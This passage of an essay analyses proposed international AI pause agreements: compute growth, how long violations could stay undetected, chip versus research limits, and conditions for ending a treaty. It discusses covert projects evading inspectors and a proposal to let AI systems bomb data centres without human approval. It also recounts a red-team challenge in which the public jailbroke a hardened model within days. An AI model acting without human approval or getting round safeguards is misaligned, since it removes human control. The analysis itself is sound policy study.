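Plan A would make China less dependent on the US by publishing AI research and letting Chinese compute grow much faster than American compute. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the US would have ten times as much compute as China before the deal but less than twice as much in 2040. Gan finds that a follower six months behind, with half the leader's compute and no help from diffusion, needs only six months to catch up. That is already less than the critical 6.89 months, so cooperation could not begin unless monitoring was cheaper than in Gan's example.

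On the other hand, compute would probably grow more slowly during Plan A's pause than Gan assumes. Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months means that it quadruples every year, while the figures that Forethought takes from a Plan A supplement imply growth by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. At those slower rates, a country that delayed cheating would gain much less research capacity by waiting, and the response window would shrink more slowly. As a rough guide, halving the growth rate should double the time that cooperation lasts. In Gan's main example, cooperation would last about three years if compute doubled every year, and well beyond the five-year pause if compute grew by a factor of 1.3 a year.

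Current trends are less clear. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that the value of OpenAI's compute has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, and that each further tenfold increase adds about a year of delay. But a dollar also buys more computing power over time, so capacity grows faster than value. The delays are therefore a better reason than the 2.2-fold figure to expect slower growth than Gan's.

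The model assumes that a secret project benefits from all the chips a country adds during the pause. Under Plan A, that would mean misusing data centres that foreign auditors were inspecting. The model fits less well if a covert project relies on chips hidden before the deal, because that project wouldn't benefit from the added chips, though it might benefit from better algorithms.

### Why chip limits and research limits aren't interchangeable

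In Gan's model, the response window shrinks during a pause only because compute keeps growing. If governments stopped adding chips, the window would stay the same length. If they banned research but let chips accumulate, it would still shrink, because a country that later broke the ban could use the extra chips.

Algorithms could also improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a fixed number of chips would become as useful for training as a stock that tripled each year, so a chip freeze isn't enough if research continues. A research ban also isn't enough if chip production continues. MIRI's agreement would track new chips but not necessarily limit their number. If that number kept rising for decades, the later a government seized its own monitored data centres, the faster it could advance, even if nobody had improved an algorithm.

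To slow algorithmic progress, Plan A accepts enormous growth in chips. Forethought calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about a day if it collapsed in 2040.

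The response window would then be far shorter than any in Gan's main example. Inspectors who needed several days to confirm a violation might be too late. Governments might also hesitate, since under Plan A most of the physical economy could depend on the factories and robots they would have to destroy. If the US broke the deal, China would suffer the economic damage without gaining the lead, because the US could have copied its new models elsewhere before the attack.

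Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would remove the delay, but it requires reliable AI, and the plan exists because people don't yet know how to build it.

Forethought tentatively prefers to start with something like Plan A*, banning new data centres and chip factories while algorithms improve slowly. If that turned out badly, governments could allow more chips later, but it would be very hard to persuade people to destroy chips that the economy had come to depend on. Forethought concedes that algorithms are more likely to leak to covert projects, and that making AI more capable with extra chips is probably safer than with new methods, because large models can reason in text that people can read and more efficient designs might not.

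Buterin's switch avoids much of this problem while it is in use because it turns off most of the chips. Those chips would all be available again when the pause ended, so the switch's value depends on what people had built in the meantime.

### Deciding when to stop

Somebody also has to decide when the limits are no longer needed. In a July 2026 study of an agreement that caps training compute, Finke looked at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them specified a condition that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly set a duration or a procedure for a dissatisfied country to leave.

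Some arms control treaties have still lasted a long time. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences had no end date and lasted 30 years, until the US withdrew. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships for about 14 years and lapsed after Japan gave notice. These are useful precedents for an agreement the length of Plan A, but both ended because a party wanted to leave, and a halt should not end that way if alignment is still unsolved.

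Finke considers several possible conditions for raising the compute limit:

- **A fixed date** is easy to verify but says nothing about whether AI has become safe. Companies that expected the limit to end would also use the last months to prepare for a sprint.
- **An absence of AI-related incidents** would be weak evidence, because the AI systems in use would be much less capable than those the agreement forbids. Somebody who wanted to keep the limit could also stage an incident.
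- **A single global project** would remove the race between companies, but it would still need its own rules about when to proceed. Any country whose participation was compulsory could keep the limit in force by refusing to join.
- **Progress in safety research** comes closest to what matters, but experts disagree about how to measure it.

Finke gives an example of how a technical test could mislead. Researchers paid people to try to get harmful answers from a system that they had strengthened against such attempts. In 3,000 hours of testing, nobody found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

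Finke therefore wouldn't write the conditions into the original agreement. It would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. These would need the members' approval. If the members couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

The compromise is sensible for governments that won't sign anything permanent. But five years is too short if alignment takes decades, and a member that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Scher and colleagues would keep the limits until the danger had passed, though they admit this may be impossible. Leaders might one day have to choose between keeping the agreement, at the risk that a covert project succeeds, and taking the risk of ending it to build superintelligence themselves.

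Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower the compute limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety. That would be more flexible than a fixed expiry date, but the agency would still need a way to judge the guarantees.

Finke would also let a member leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, but one company completed a frontier data centre in about four. If members could leave within four months, they could resume development before that country was ready. Four months is fairly short notice, at the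 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

The calculation assumes that a training run at the limit needs about as much compute as one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is much lower than that, and a site with 10,000 H100s could reach it in little more than a day. An outsider might need far less than four months to fit out a building that small, or might already have one. The run could then finish before the notice period ended and members were free to respond.
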